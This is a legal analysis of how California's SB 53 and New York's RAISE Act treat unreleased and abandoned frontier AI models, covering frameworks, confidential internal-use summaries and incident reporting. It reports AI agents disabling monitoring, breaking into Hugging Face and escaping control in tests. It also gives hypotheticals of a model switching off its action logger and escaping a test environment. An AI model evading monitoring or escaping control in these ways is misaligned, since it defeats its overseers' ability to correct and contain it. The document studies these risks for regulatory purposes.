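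The report on C usually need not mention B. The required information all concerns the model the company is deploying, and the risk summaries cover assessments of "catastrophic risks from the frontier model", which is C. B is relevant only if the company relied on its tests of B. For instance, it might have measured B's knowledge of dangerous pathogens and decided that C, which had the same pretraining, did not need a new test. The tests of B would then be part of the assessment of C, and an honest summary would have to include them. The company would still not have to explain why it abandoned B. Leaving B out could violate the separate ban on misleading statements if it gave readers a false picture of C's risks.

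The same analysis would apply to GPT-6.2 Astra if OpenAI built it from GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it released the model. In the highlights that thezvi quotes, OpenAI compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, which is sensible because customers already had that version and were deciding whether to switch. The law does not require a comparison with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved.

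OpenAI also publishes documents for smaller changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, describes updated versions of two other models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra, a separate model despite the similar name. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, its list of system cards, includes another addendum for an update to Luna on 29 October. So the vagueness of "substantially modified" has not kept OpenAI from documenting updates to models it offers to customers. But these documents do not establish which changes meet that legal standard, because a company can publish more than the law requires.

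### New York's earlier definition

New York's legislature originally chose a much broader meaning of "deploy". In the 2025 text printed by the New York State Senate, the word meant "to use a frontier model" as well as to make one foreseeably available to third parties, so a developer could deploy a model without giving anyone outside the company access to it. The definition made exceptions for training or developing "the frontier model", for evaluating it "or other frontier models", and for complying with federal or state laws.

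These exceptions separate some internal uses that look very similar:

| What the company does with its unreleased model | Deployment under the 2025 text? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff draft advertisements or answer customers' emails with it | Yes | Ordinary use, with no exception |
| Engineers write code for the company's products with it | Yes | Ordinary use, with no exception |
| The model attempts tasks during its own reinforcement learning | No | Training the frontier model |
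| Staff test whether it will deceive them | No | Evaluating the frontier model |
| The model grades another frontier model's safety tests | No | Evaluating other frontier models |
| The model writes training code or training examples for its successor | Probably yes | The exception for training and developing covers "the frontier model", apparently the one in use |
| The model scores its successor's attempts during reinforcement learning | Unclear | Scoring is a kind of evaluation, but here it serves to train a different model |
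| Staff prepare a legally required safety filing with it | Probably no | Complying with the law |

The most important use is training a successor, because AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. The legislature added "or other frontier models" to the exception for evaluation but not to the one for training and developing. A company could argue that the training exception still applies because improving a successor is part of developing frontier models, but the difference in wording counts against that argument.

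Before any use that counted as deployment, a large developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place, publish a redacted copy of the protocol, and send one to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division. It would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The 2025 text also prohibited deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways. A company could therefore have broken the law by letting its own engineers use a dangerous enough model. Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act contains such a prohibition.

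The public might still have learned little about an abandoned model under the 2025 text, because the protocol described the company's procedures and the test results stayed in its files. If OpenAI's engineers had used GPT-6.1 Astra for ordinary programming partly in New York, these duties would have applied, but OpenAI could have met them without announcing that the model existed. If the engineers had only tested it, the evaluation exception would have applied. That exception covered even risky tests, such as the cybersecurity exercise in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

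### Whether release is the right trigger

Tying the transparency report to release informs customers, who most obviously need it. They have to decide whether to trust a model with their work, and unlike the company's own engineers, they cannot run the tests that its developer ran. But an unreleased model can also affect people outside the company. Mint reports that many of the publicly known security incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never planned to release. A transparency report would not have protected the organizations whose websites those agents entered, since knowing a model's supported languages and intended uses does not help anyone keep it out. A summary of the risk assessments might have been more useful, at least as a warning of what such models could do.

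Trade secrets are another reason to wait for release. Competitors could learn from a public report on an unreleased model what the developer was working on, which methods had failed and roughly when to expect its next product. Developers can redact such details, but a redacted report still reveals that the model exists. Publishing six months after the developer abandons the model would address much of this concern, as would a confidential report to the state, like the existing internal-use summary.

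Reporting on every checkpoint and experiment would also burden developers, who produce many of both, and would be of little use to anyone. A legislature could instead require a report at some point between the first checkpoint and public release. One possible trigger is "extensive" internal use, which developers must already address in their frameworks. Another is the cancellation of a planned release. OpenAI had already tested GPT-6.1 Astra and planned its launch when it changed course, so a short public report would probably have taken little extra work. Both triggers have weaknesses, since "extensive" is vague and a company could avoid the second by not setting a launch date until it was sure it would release the model.

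The main problem with the present rule is that it leaves out failed models. Suppose a company trains ten models, abandons three because they deceive their testers, and publishes reports on the other seven. A researcher who read all seven reports might conclude that the company's training methods rarely produce deceptive models, even though three of the ten were deceptive. Developers can fairly reply that some models fail because of a training mistake that has little bearing on their products, but outsiders cannot judge that without knowing what went wrong.

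The rule may also give companies that want to avoid publicity a reason to keep their most capable models internal, since they can use those models for research without publishing a transparency report. This incentive is probably weak by itself, because releasing a model earns far more than a report costs.

A duty to report on abandoned models could discourage companies from looking for faults. A large developer has to summarize only the assessments it carried out, so the less it tested, the less it would have to report. The same problem exists for released models, but there the developer has a commercial reason to show customers that it tested carefully. It has no such reason with an abandoned model, so a reporting duty would work better with a minimum standard of testing.

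## Internal use: published frameworks and confidential summaries

SB 53 and the RAISE Act directly mention unreleased models or internal use in two duties they place on large frontier developers. These developers must publish and follow a framework, and they must send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### What a framework must cover

A framework must apply to the developer's "frontier models", and neither law makes an exception for models that the company keeps to itself. The California Legislature listed ten subjects that every framework must address, and New York copied the list. Some of them, such as the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its use of outside assessors, concern any frontier model. These matter most for unreleased ones:

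- how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally";
- how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized changes or transfers, by insiders as well as outsiders;
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The requirement to describe a review applies equally to extensive internal use and deployment. This makes sense because a company's engineers may rely on a model for months before customers see it, and may give it access to sensitive systems that no customer could reach.

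Neither law defines "extensively". Suppose 20 engineers give one model administrator access to all of a company's servers, while 5,000 employees use another only to draft emails. The email model is used more extensively in the ordinary sense, but the model with server access poses the greater risk. A developer can set its own threshold in its framework, for example by requiring a review before more than 500 people use a model or before it gets administrator access.

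If the framework doesn't address this, use can also grow with no clear point at which the review is due. A company might give a model to 50 engineers, then to 300, then to anyone who asks, and later claim that it never decided to use the model extensively. A court would probably reject that claim because managers approved each expansion, but it might struggle to determine which expansion required the review.

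The phrase "unreleased model weights" is also ambiguous. It could mean the weights of an unreleased model, or any weights the company hasn't released, including those of a model that customers can use only through the company's servers. The weights of an abandoned frontier model fit both meanings, so the developer must describe how it protects them and keep to that description for as long as it has them. It may redact details that would help a thief. Neither law requires it to delete the weights.

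In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited that report when he sued OpenAI in November, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 required OpenAI to describe in its framework how it managed the risk of models circumventing oversight, and to do what it described. It did not require monitoring that no model could disable, so the failure would violate this duty only if OpenAI had also broken a commitment in its framework.

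The listed subjects do not explicitly include training or storage, but a framework should probably cover both. SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, which can arise from either. A framework that ignored a dangerous model until staff began using it would omit part of what the law defines as catastrophic risk.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

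Neither law sets a minimum standard for these protocols. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, that developers need only disclose "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

Under the enacted text, a framework has to contain protocols for assessing the risks of internal use. This makes it difficult for a developer to announce that it doesn't assess them, though the word "whether" suggests that it could. But the protocols can be very modest. One company could promise that an outside laboratory will test every model for two weeks before any employee uses it, another could promise that a manager will fill in a one-page form, and both would comply if they did what they promised.

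The more cautious company also takes the greater legal risk. If it skips the outside test for one model, it violates its framework, even if its own staff tested that model far more thoroughly than the other company's manager did. This gives developers a reason to promise little. Customers, investors and researchers may press them to promise more by comparing frameworks and criticizing weak ones, but they can only judge what the companies publish.

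California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each subject, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. A sentence such as "we consider the risks carefully before using a model internally" might satisfy California's law but would probably fail New York's, under which a developer should at least explain who considers the risks, when, and on what evidence. Most developers will presumably want a single framework for both states, so New York's wording may lead to more detailed frameworks in California too. It doesn't require stricter frameworks, since a developer can describe a weak review in detail.

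Ziosi and colleagues list how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California faces as it implements SB 53. No state agency has general power to set the level of detail by regulation, so it depends on which frameworks the attorney general is willing to challenge, or on new legislation. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the governor's expert panel has recommended a larger change, in which the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards.

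Developers can also change their own frameworks. They have 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so a developer could use and abandon a model before publishing the change that allowed its use. Suppose a company's framework requires an outside test before extensive internal use. The company drops the requirement on 1 March, gives an untested model to 4,000 employees on 2 March, abandons the model on 20 March, and publishes the new framework on 30 March.

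The attorney general could argue that the old framework still applied on 2 March, because the law requires companies to comply with the framework they publish, and the old one was still on the website. The company would reply that the law treats making a change and publishing it as separate steps, and that the 30-day window for publishing would be pointless if a change took effect only on publication. The company's argument seems somewhat stronger. The company would still have to publish a justification, but it would not have to mention the model.

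### What five developers had promised by December 2025

Large AI developers began publishing safety policies in 2023, before any law required them to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It updated the report in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. The table gives METR's findings for five of the developers.

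| Developer | Policy METR examined | Main risks covered | Conditions for halting development? | Timing of evaluations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous AI research; cyber operations | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Yes | Yes |
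| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | The same weapons as Anthropic; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (METR gives no version number) | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological risks | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (METR gives no version number) | Malicious use; loss of control | No | No |

These policies show what kinds of commitments companies were willing to make about models before release. The policies are not necessarily the rules that bind the five companies today. Anthropic, for example, replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026, and a developer can meet its legal duty with a separate document.

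All five promised to secure their model weights. OpenAI's policy was the most explicit about unreleased models. It set two thresholds, High and Critical, for how much a model's abilities could add to the risk of severe harm. A model that reached High needed appropriate security controls during development, but OpenAI didn't have to sufficiently reduce the other risks until it deployed the model. A model that reached Critical also needed safeguards against those other risks during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI would therefore have breached its policy if it had trained a Critical model without them, even if it never released the model.

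Meta's policy treated abandoning a model as a possible safety measure. Meta promised to stop development if it assessed a model as having reached the policy's critical threshold and could not mitigate the risk. In that case, Meta would assess the model before abandoning it. But that promise does not commit Meta to assessing every model it drops, including those it drops for being slow or expensive.

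Google DeepMind had thresholds for misalignment and for a model's ability to do machine learning research. Both are relevant inside a company, where a model might speed up the development of its successor or work against the researchers supervising it. Meta's framework listed neither risk. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required frameworks to address models that circumvent oversight, so a framework limited to the risks Meta listed would no longer be enough.

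xAI's policy shows how wording can weaken a duty to comply. It described thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". If a developer says only that it may use a procedure, it does not break its word by not using it.

METR identified nine elements that these policies had in common. None required a company to assess a model before abandoning it or to keep a record of it afterward, though an individual company could still have promised to do so. The closest were commitments about when to evaluate models, which METR found was usually before deployment, during training and after deployment. If a framework promises a test at fixed points during training, SB 53 requires the developer to run that test on every covered frontier model, including any the developer later abandons.

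### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its own framework, and therefore SB 53. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had just released. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said it was the first model to reach the High category for cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

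OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards were meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

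The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

The dispute was therefore partly factual, about how autonomous the model was, and partly legal, about what OpenAI had promised. On the legal question, OpenAI relied on an explanation it published in the model's safety report. OpenAI had no further duty to publish the explanation if it only clarified the existing rule, but if it materially changed the rule, OpenAI had to publish a modified framework with a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not specify whether a court should interpret unclear wording in favor of the developer that wrote it. A court might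 well refuse to, because doing so would reward vague drafting.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. An investigation could therefore begin and end without the public knowing.

The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex. The release gave it a safety report and Altman's statement about the risk category to compare with the framework. If OpenAI had kept the model for its own engineers, outsiders would have had the framework but no public account of how OpenAI applied it. OpenAI would still have had to keep any promises that covered internal use, but only its staff, or an investigator who knew to ask, could have checked whether it did.

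Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. As he described it, a company must adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it, and either follow or change it. For an unreleased model, outsiders can usually check only that the plan exists.

### Whether training and testing are internal use

The framework and the internal-use summary both depend on what "internal use" means, and neither law defines it. Employees' ordinary work with a model, such as writing code or analyzing data, clearly qualifies, as does using one model to produce training examples for another. Storing a model that nobody runs probably doesn't qualify, because the definition of catastrophic risk lists "storage" separately from "use".

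That definition also lists "development" separately, which suggests that training is not use. This inference is convincing for pretraining, when the model only predicts text. It is less convincing for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempting a programming task may do exactly what it would do for an engineer, with the same opportunities to cause damage. Still, the company is running the model mainly to change it, so "development" seems the more natural word.

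It is harder to say whether testing a model counts as using it. The definition of deployment suggests that it can, because its exception for outsiders who are mainly developing or evaluating a model would hardly be necessary if evaluation never counted as use. A company could still argue that evaluating a model is part of developing it, and that people don't normally say they are using a car when they crash-test it.

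The incident reporting forms offer some further support for counting tests as internal use. Both states must ask whether an incident "was associated with internal use". The question is obviously meant to distinguish incidents inside the company from those involving customers. If tests were not internal use, a company would have to answer "no" for a model that escaped during a test in its own data center.

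New York's repealed 2025 text is weaker evidence for the same reading. It excluded training and evaluation from deployment, which suggests that the drafters thought both would otherwise count as use. But the current law uses a different phrase and comes from a rewrite based on California's text.

Internal use seems best read as including tests in which the model acts, but probably not pretraining. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning counts, but SB 53's instruction to interpret the act liberally favors including it, since an unfinished model that gets around its oversight poses much the same risk as a finished one.

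If testing is not internal use, a developer could assess the catastrophic risk from its tests and leave the assessment out of its summaries, so the state might not hear about some of the riskiest things companies do. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

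### What the summaries have to include

A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but this provision does not require it to make an assessment. That obligation comes indirectly from the published framework, because the developer must describe there how it assesses the risk from internal use and then do what it described. If it promises an assessment only before extensive use, it can let a small team use a model without assessing the risk, and it will have no assessment to summarize for the state.

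The internal-use provision covers "any" assessment that exists, while transparency reports have to summarize only the assessments that a developer made under its framework. A memo that a security team wrote on its own initiative should therefore count if it examines how using the model inside the company could lead to a catastrophe. A study by an outside evaluator arguably should too. A chat message saying that a model "seems risky" is probably too slight to be an assessment.

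SB 53 requires OES to set up a way to submit summaries of assessments of "the potential for" catastrophic risk, a phrase that covers an assessment whatever its result. A developer might argue that an assessment that found no material risk isn't an assessment "of catastrophic risk", because a catastrophic risk has to be material. But that reading would let a company avoid filing by concluding that its models were safe, which might be the conclusion the state most wants to check.

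Neither law has an exception that removes an assessment from the summary if the company later abandons the model. If a company assessed a model in February and abandoned it in March, the assessment still belongs in the next summary. The company has no assessment to include if it abandoned the model before anyone assessed it.

The laws also leave the content of a summary largely to the developer, since they don't list required contents as they do for transparency reports. A developer could write, "We assessed four models and found the risk acceptable," without naming the models or mentioning that it had abandoned two of them. A regulator could fairly object that a summary should include the main reasons for the assessment's conclusion, but even a good summary might omit what happened to the model afterward.

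A summary also doesn't have to describe how much a company uses its models to build new ones. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the governor's panel wants developers to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI development. That disclosure would give the state information about internal use even when a company had made no assessment.

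### Schedules and filings

In California, a developer that doesn't want to report every three months can set another schedule by informing OES in writing. The schedule has to be "reasonable", but SB 53 does not require OES to approve it. A developer could report once a year unless the attorney general persuaded a court that a year was too long.

In New York, the developer must request a different schedule and the state office must agree to it, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The office can therefore refuse a yearly schedule without going to court. It might also agree only if the developer promptly reports certain events, such as withdrawing a model because it evaded monitoring.

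Even a quarterly schedule can leave a long gap between an assessment and its summary. Suppose a company finishes an assessment on 2 January 2027. New York's deadline for that quarter's summary is 30 April, 118 days later. In that time the company could use the model, discover a serious problem and abandon the model. It would not have to tell the state before the deadline unless the problem was a critical safety incident, which must be reported much sooner.

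Both laws refer to "written updates, as appropriate" in connection with alternative schedules. The phrase follows the words about communicating the schedule, so it probably means that the developer should tell the state when the schedule changes. If it instead means updates about the assessments, a developer might have to report an important new finding between its regular dates.

California was still setting up its reporting system when the duty began. In early 2026, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an article for company lawyers, noted that OES had not yet released the official system and was providing contact details in the meantime. By May, OES had a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page.

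The page does not show how many summaries OES has received or which companies sent them, and the public may never find out. SB 53 requires OES to publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, starting by January 2027, but that report does not have to cover the summaries. A developer could announce that it had filed a summary, but neither law requires it to.

The states also differ in who may see the summaries. New York's office may share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general where appropriate. SB 53 has a similar provision for incident reports and employees' reports, but that provision does not mention internal-use summaries. SB 53 limits access to the summaries to personnel with a specific need to know. California's attorney general, the only official who can sue under SB 53, therefore has no express right to receive the summaries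 that might reveal a violation.

### A model withdrawn after two weeks

Suppose a large frontier developer in San Francisco finishes training a model called Heron in early January 2027. Company engineers in Manhattan helped train it, so both laws apply. The company's framework requires a written risk assessment before more than 200 employees use a model, and a weekly check of the model's activity logs during internal use.

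On 7 January, the safety team completes an assessment and concludes that Heron is unlikely to escape the company's control. On 11 January, 300 engineers start using it to write software. The first weekly check turns up nothing unusual, but the second shows that Heron has twice switched off a program that recorded its actions. The company withdraws Heron on 25 January, abandons plans to sell it, and keeps the weights.

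The company has followed its framework so far. It made the assessment before passing 200 users and checked the logs on time. The assessment was too optimistic, but neither law penalizes an honest mistake of this kind. If the company had skipped the assessment, it would have violated its framework on 11 January, and withdrawing Heron two weeks later would not have changed that. It must continue to protect the weights as its framework describes. It does not have to investigate why Heron switched off the program unless the framework or another duty requires it.

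New York should receive a summary of the 7 January assessment by 30 April. If the company has told OES it will report every June and December, and that schedule is reasonable, California may not receive one until the end of June, more than five months after the company withdrew Heron. The company could accurately report in the summary that the safety team considered an escape unlikely. If it wrote no further assessment, the internal-use provision would not clearly require the company to add that Heron had later switched off the recording program. Leaving this out might still make the summary misleading, which is a separate violation.

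Suppose the safety team writes a second memo on 27 January, which concludes that Heron could have escaped control if it had also found an administrator's password. That memo assesses a catastrophic risk from internal use if the escape could foreseeably have caused harm on the statutory scale. Its summary would be due on the same dates, even though nobody was using Heron when the team wrote the memo. The company could avoid producing the memo and summary by closing the matter without a written analysis, unless its framework promised one.

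If the company had run a smaller trial, giving Heron to 150 engineers, its framework would not have required an assessment. It could have withdrawn the model after the same discovery and filed no summary that mentioned it. OES and the New York office could not have told from the filings that Heron had existed.

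## Which incidents must be reported, and whether release matters

A company that withdraws a model without assessing it may have nothing to summarize for the state, but it must still report any critical safety incident involving that model. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require that the event caused harm, and the fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.

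### Whether the model must have been released

The California Legislature requires developers to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) contains the same words. This wording doesn't mention release, and a model that a company abandoned but kept is still one of "its" frontier models. Both legislatures explicitly made deployment a condition for the transparency report, so they seem to have left it out here deliberately.

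Both states' reporting forms include a question about internal use, which shows that incidents inside a company can be reportable. This doesn't prove that the reporting duty covers models the company never released, because companies also use their released models internally.

A company arguing that incident reporting applies only to released models could cite one of SB 53's opening findings, which says that incident reporting systems "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of artificial intelligence". It could argue that the Legislature wanted to track products once they were on the market, much as regulators track the side effects of medicines. The bill's history offers some support for this reading. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented the incident provisions as a form of post-deployment monitoring. A summary for the full Assembly,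 which repeated much of the committee's analysis, described the incidents as those that "have materialized as a result of the use of their models".

This argument is weak. The finding describes one benefit of incident reporting and doesn't limit reports to that purpose. The word "use" in the Assembly summary can include internal use. The summary is also incomplete, since a thief can steal a model's weights without anyone using the model.

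The Legislature also found that timely reports help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" in frontier models that may threaten the public. Capabilities emerge during training, and developers often discover them in tests before release. The finding is broader than the law's requirements, because a developer doesn't have to report a new capability as such. But it suggests that the Legislature was thinking about more than released products.

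Legislators added the finding about emerging capabilities and the question about internal use late. The July 2025 version of the bill, reproduced in an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, had neither, though it already had the finding about post-deployment impacts. Legislators would have had little reason to make these additions to a system meant only for released models.

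California's incident reporting requirement almost certainly covers models that have not been released. The best evidence is SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes risks from a developer's "development" and "storage" of a model as well as from deployment. Harm from such a risk is one kind of critical safety incident, so the definition covers a catastrophe that a model causes during training, which a release requirement would exclude. Courts don't normally use a legislative finding to add a condition that the rest of a statute lacks, and they are even less likely to do so here because SB 53 must be interpreted liberally.

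The case is simpler in New York. The RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so it covers a model that a company only develops there.

### Three kinds of incident that require harm

Release may not matter, but harm usually does. SB 53 lists three kinds of incident that require it, and New York's rewrite largely copied them:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, including changing or copying them, if someone dies or suffers a bodily injury as a result;
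- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- a loss of control over a frontier model, if it kills or physically injures someone.

Suppose a company abandons a model because it gives expert help with dangerous pathogens, but keeps the weights on a server. In March 2027 a thief copies them, and so far nobody has been hurt. The company doesn't have to report the theft as any of these three kinds of incident. The first requires an injury. The second involves a catastrophic risk, which means a model doing something, such as carrying out a cyberattack. Nobody has run the stolen copy, so the theft doesn't qualify, even if the weights cost $2 billion to produce.

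If someone uses the stolen model in October to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies as a result, the theft becomes reportable. But the company may never connect the death to the theft, because it has logs of what the model does on its own servers and none from the thief's machines. California's deadline runs from discovery, so a company that doesn't make the connection doesn't miss the deadline. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents. A company could promise there to look for signs that someone is using its stolen weights, but neither law requires it to.

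The category doesn't specify who must take or alter the weights. It could cover an employee copying them without permission or a model copying its own weights to an outside server, but in both cases someone would have to be injured.

Suppose an abandoned model breaks out of its test environment while engineers are studying why it failed, and it destroys data at three other companies, causing $40 million in damage. The engineers have lost control of the model in any ordinary sense, but the third category requires death or bodily injury. The damage is also far below the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk. The company would have to report the escape only if it met the conditions of the deception category. The same would be true of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 if it injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage.

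SB 53 is less clear about whether a company must report an attack that could have caused a catastrophe but was stopped in time. Suppose a model's attack could foreseeably have caused $3 billion in damage, but security staff limit it to $300 million. A regulator could argue that the risk materialized when the attack took place and that the $300 million is the resulting harm, since the category sets no minimum amount. The company would reply that a catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of more than $1 billion in damage, so it materializes only if the damage is that large. The company's reading fits the definition better, although the regulator could again cite the instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally.

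The definition also requires a catastrophic risk to be foreseeable, so a company could argue that it need not report an unforeseeable disaster. That argument would make little difference if a model escaped and killed people, because the company would have to report a loss of control anyway. It could matter if the model did $2 billion in damage but injured no one.

If the escaped model instead changes the settings of a heating plant and a maintenance worker burns a hand, the company must report the injury, even though it had already abandoned the model. Injury to one person is enough to require a report, whereas $900 million in damage is not. The injury can also be minor, because the category refers to "bodily injury", while the definition of catastrophic risk refers to "serious injury".

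Neither law defines "loss of control". Before a model is released, the people most likely to be hurt are the company's own staff, and a loss of control may be hard to distinguish from an ordinary workplace accident. Suppose a model under test operates a robot arm, which breaks a technician's wrist. If the arm stopped as soon as the technician pressed the stop button, the company probably hadn't lost control of the model, but it had if the model had disabled the button. The case is harder if nobody was watching. The company could claim that it was able to stop the model at any time, and a regulator could answer that this ability means little if nobody knows when to use it.

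### How California narrowed its bill

The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered far more incidents. It would have required a company to report unauthorized access to a model's weights even if no one was hurt, and a loss of control if it damaged property. The company in the examples would have had to report both the theft of its weights and the $40 million escape.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed another kind of reportable incident, and Senator Wiener agreed, but the enacted law doesn't include it. Developers would have had to report the first time a model reached a threshold for dangerous capabilities or catastrophic risk set in their own safety protocols. This would have been especially important for unreleased models, because developers often test for such capabilities before release. A company that abandoned a model because it crossed a threshold would still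 have had to tell the state within 15 days.

By 11 September, legislators had limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". It didn't say which objection led to each change, but the July analysis quotes several objections relevant to this one.

The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups asked legislators to "eliminate vague triggers" for incident reports. They also argued that developers couldn't report incidents in systems that other companies had built with their models, because the developers didn't control those systems. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that the bill included abstract risks, such as a model evading human control. It feared that companies could be investigated for what a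 model might enable rather than what it had "demonstrably done".

Requiring reports only when an incident causes harm answers some of these objections. A company can usually tell whether someone has been injured more easily than it can judge how serious a near miss was. This rule also excludes minor security breaches, such as an employee opening a file of model weights without permission and closing it again.

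The objection about other companies' systems is weak for unreleased models, though, because no outside business has built a product with them and the developer controls every authorized copy. The harm requirement still applies to these models, and it may exclude a larger share of their incidents. A model confined to a company's computers has fewer opportunities to injure anyone than one with millions of users, so the first signs of danger are more likely to be near misses.

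SB 53's whistleblower provisions contain a second definition of a critical safety incident, which covers unauthorized access to model weights that results in death, injury, or property damage. The definition used for the reporting duty leaves out property damage. This may be an oversight from the late amendments. But the difference makes it hard to argue that property damage is enough to require a report, because the Legislature included it in the whistleblower definition.

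### New York's earlier "safety incident"

The 2025 New York text, as printed by the New York State Senate, also covered near misses. It required large developers to report a "safety incident", which could be a known case of critical harm (a disaster on the scale of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage). It could also be any of the following, if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

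- a frontier model autonomously doing something other than at a user's request;
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- the critical failure of a technical or administrative control;
- unauthorized use of a frontier model.

None of these four required anyone to be hurt, but the condition about evidence excluded many minor events. A model that sent an email nobody had asked for would have acted autonomously, but the email would ordinarily be little evidence of whether the model might kill 100 people. If the model had switched off its own monitoring and then tried to copy itself to an outside server, the developer would have found it much harder to deny an increased risk.

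The condition could have caused disputes about borderline cases. Suppose a company's monitoring of an unreleased model failed for a week, and the model did nothing unusual in that time. A regulator might have said that the failure increased the risk because the company could not have noticed an attack. The company might have replied that an uneventful week was no evidence of danger. It would also have had an incentive to investigate as little as possible, because it might find evidence that made the failure reportable.

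The table compares SB 53 with the two earlier texts. The column for the July 2025 California bill includes the amendments Wiener had accepted by then, and the SB 53 column omits the deception category.

| Event involving an unreleased model | SB 53 as enacted | California bill, July 2025 | 2025 New York text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report | Report if the theft shows an increased risk of critical harm |
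| The model escapes and causes $40 million in damage, with no injuries | No report | Report | Report if the escape shows an increased risk of critical harm |
| The model escapes and injures one person | Report | Report | Report if the escape shows an increased risk of critical harm |
| The model crosses the company's own danger threshold for the first time in a test | No report | Report | Probably no report, unless the test also involved a listed kind of incident |
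| Monitoring fails for a week, and the model does nothing unusual | No report | No report | Report if the failure is critical and shows an increased risk of critical harm |

The 2025 New York text was less clear than the current laws about whether developers had to report incidents involving unreleased models. It required a developer to report incidents affecting "the frontier model", in a section that began with what a developer had to do before deploying one. A company could have argued that "the" model meant one it had deployed or was about to deploy. This argument would have helped mainly with models the company had only trained and tested, because the text counted many internal uses as deployment. The current laws refer to "one or more of its frontier models", which leaves less room for the argument.

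### Deadlines

California's enacted law gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. The committee's September synopsis instead counts the 15 days from the incident itself. The difference can be large if a company learns months later that someone has stolen an abandoned model.

New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or when it learns enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. The clock should start at the earlier of these two dates. A developer might argue that it can choose the later one, but a company normally has a reasonable belief before it makes a formal determination, so that reading would make the reference to reasonable belief pointless.

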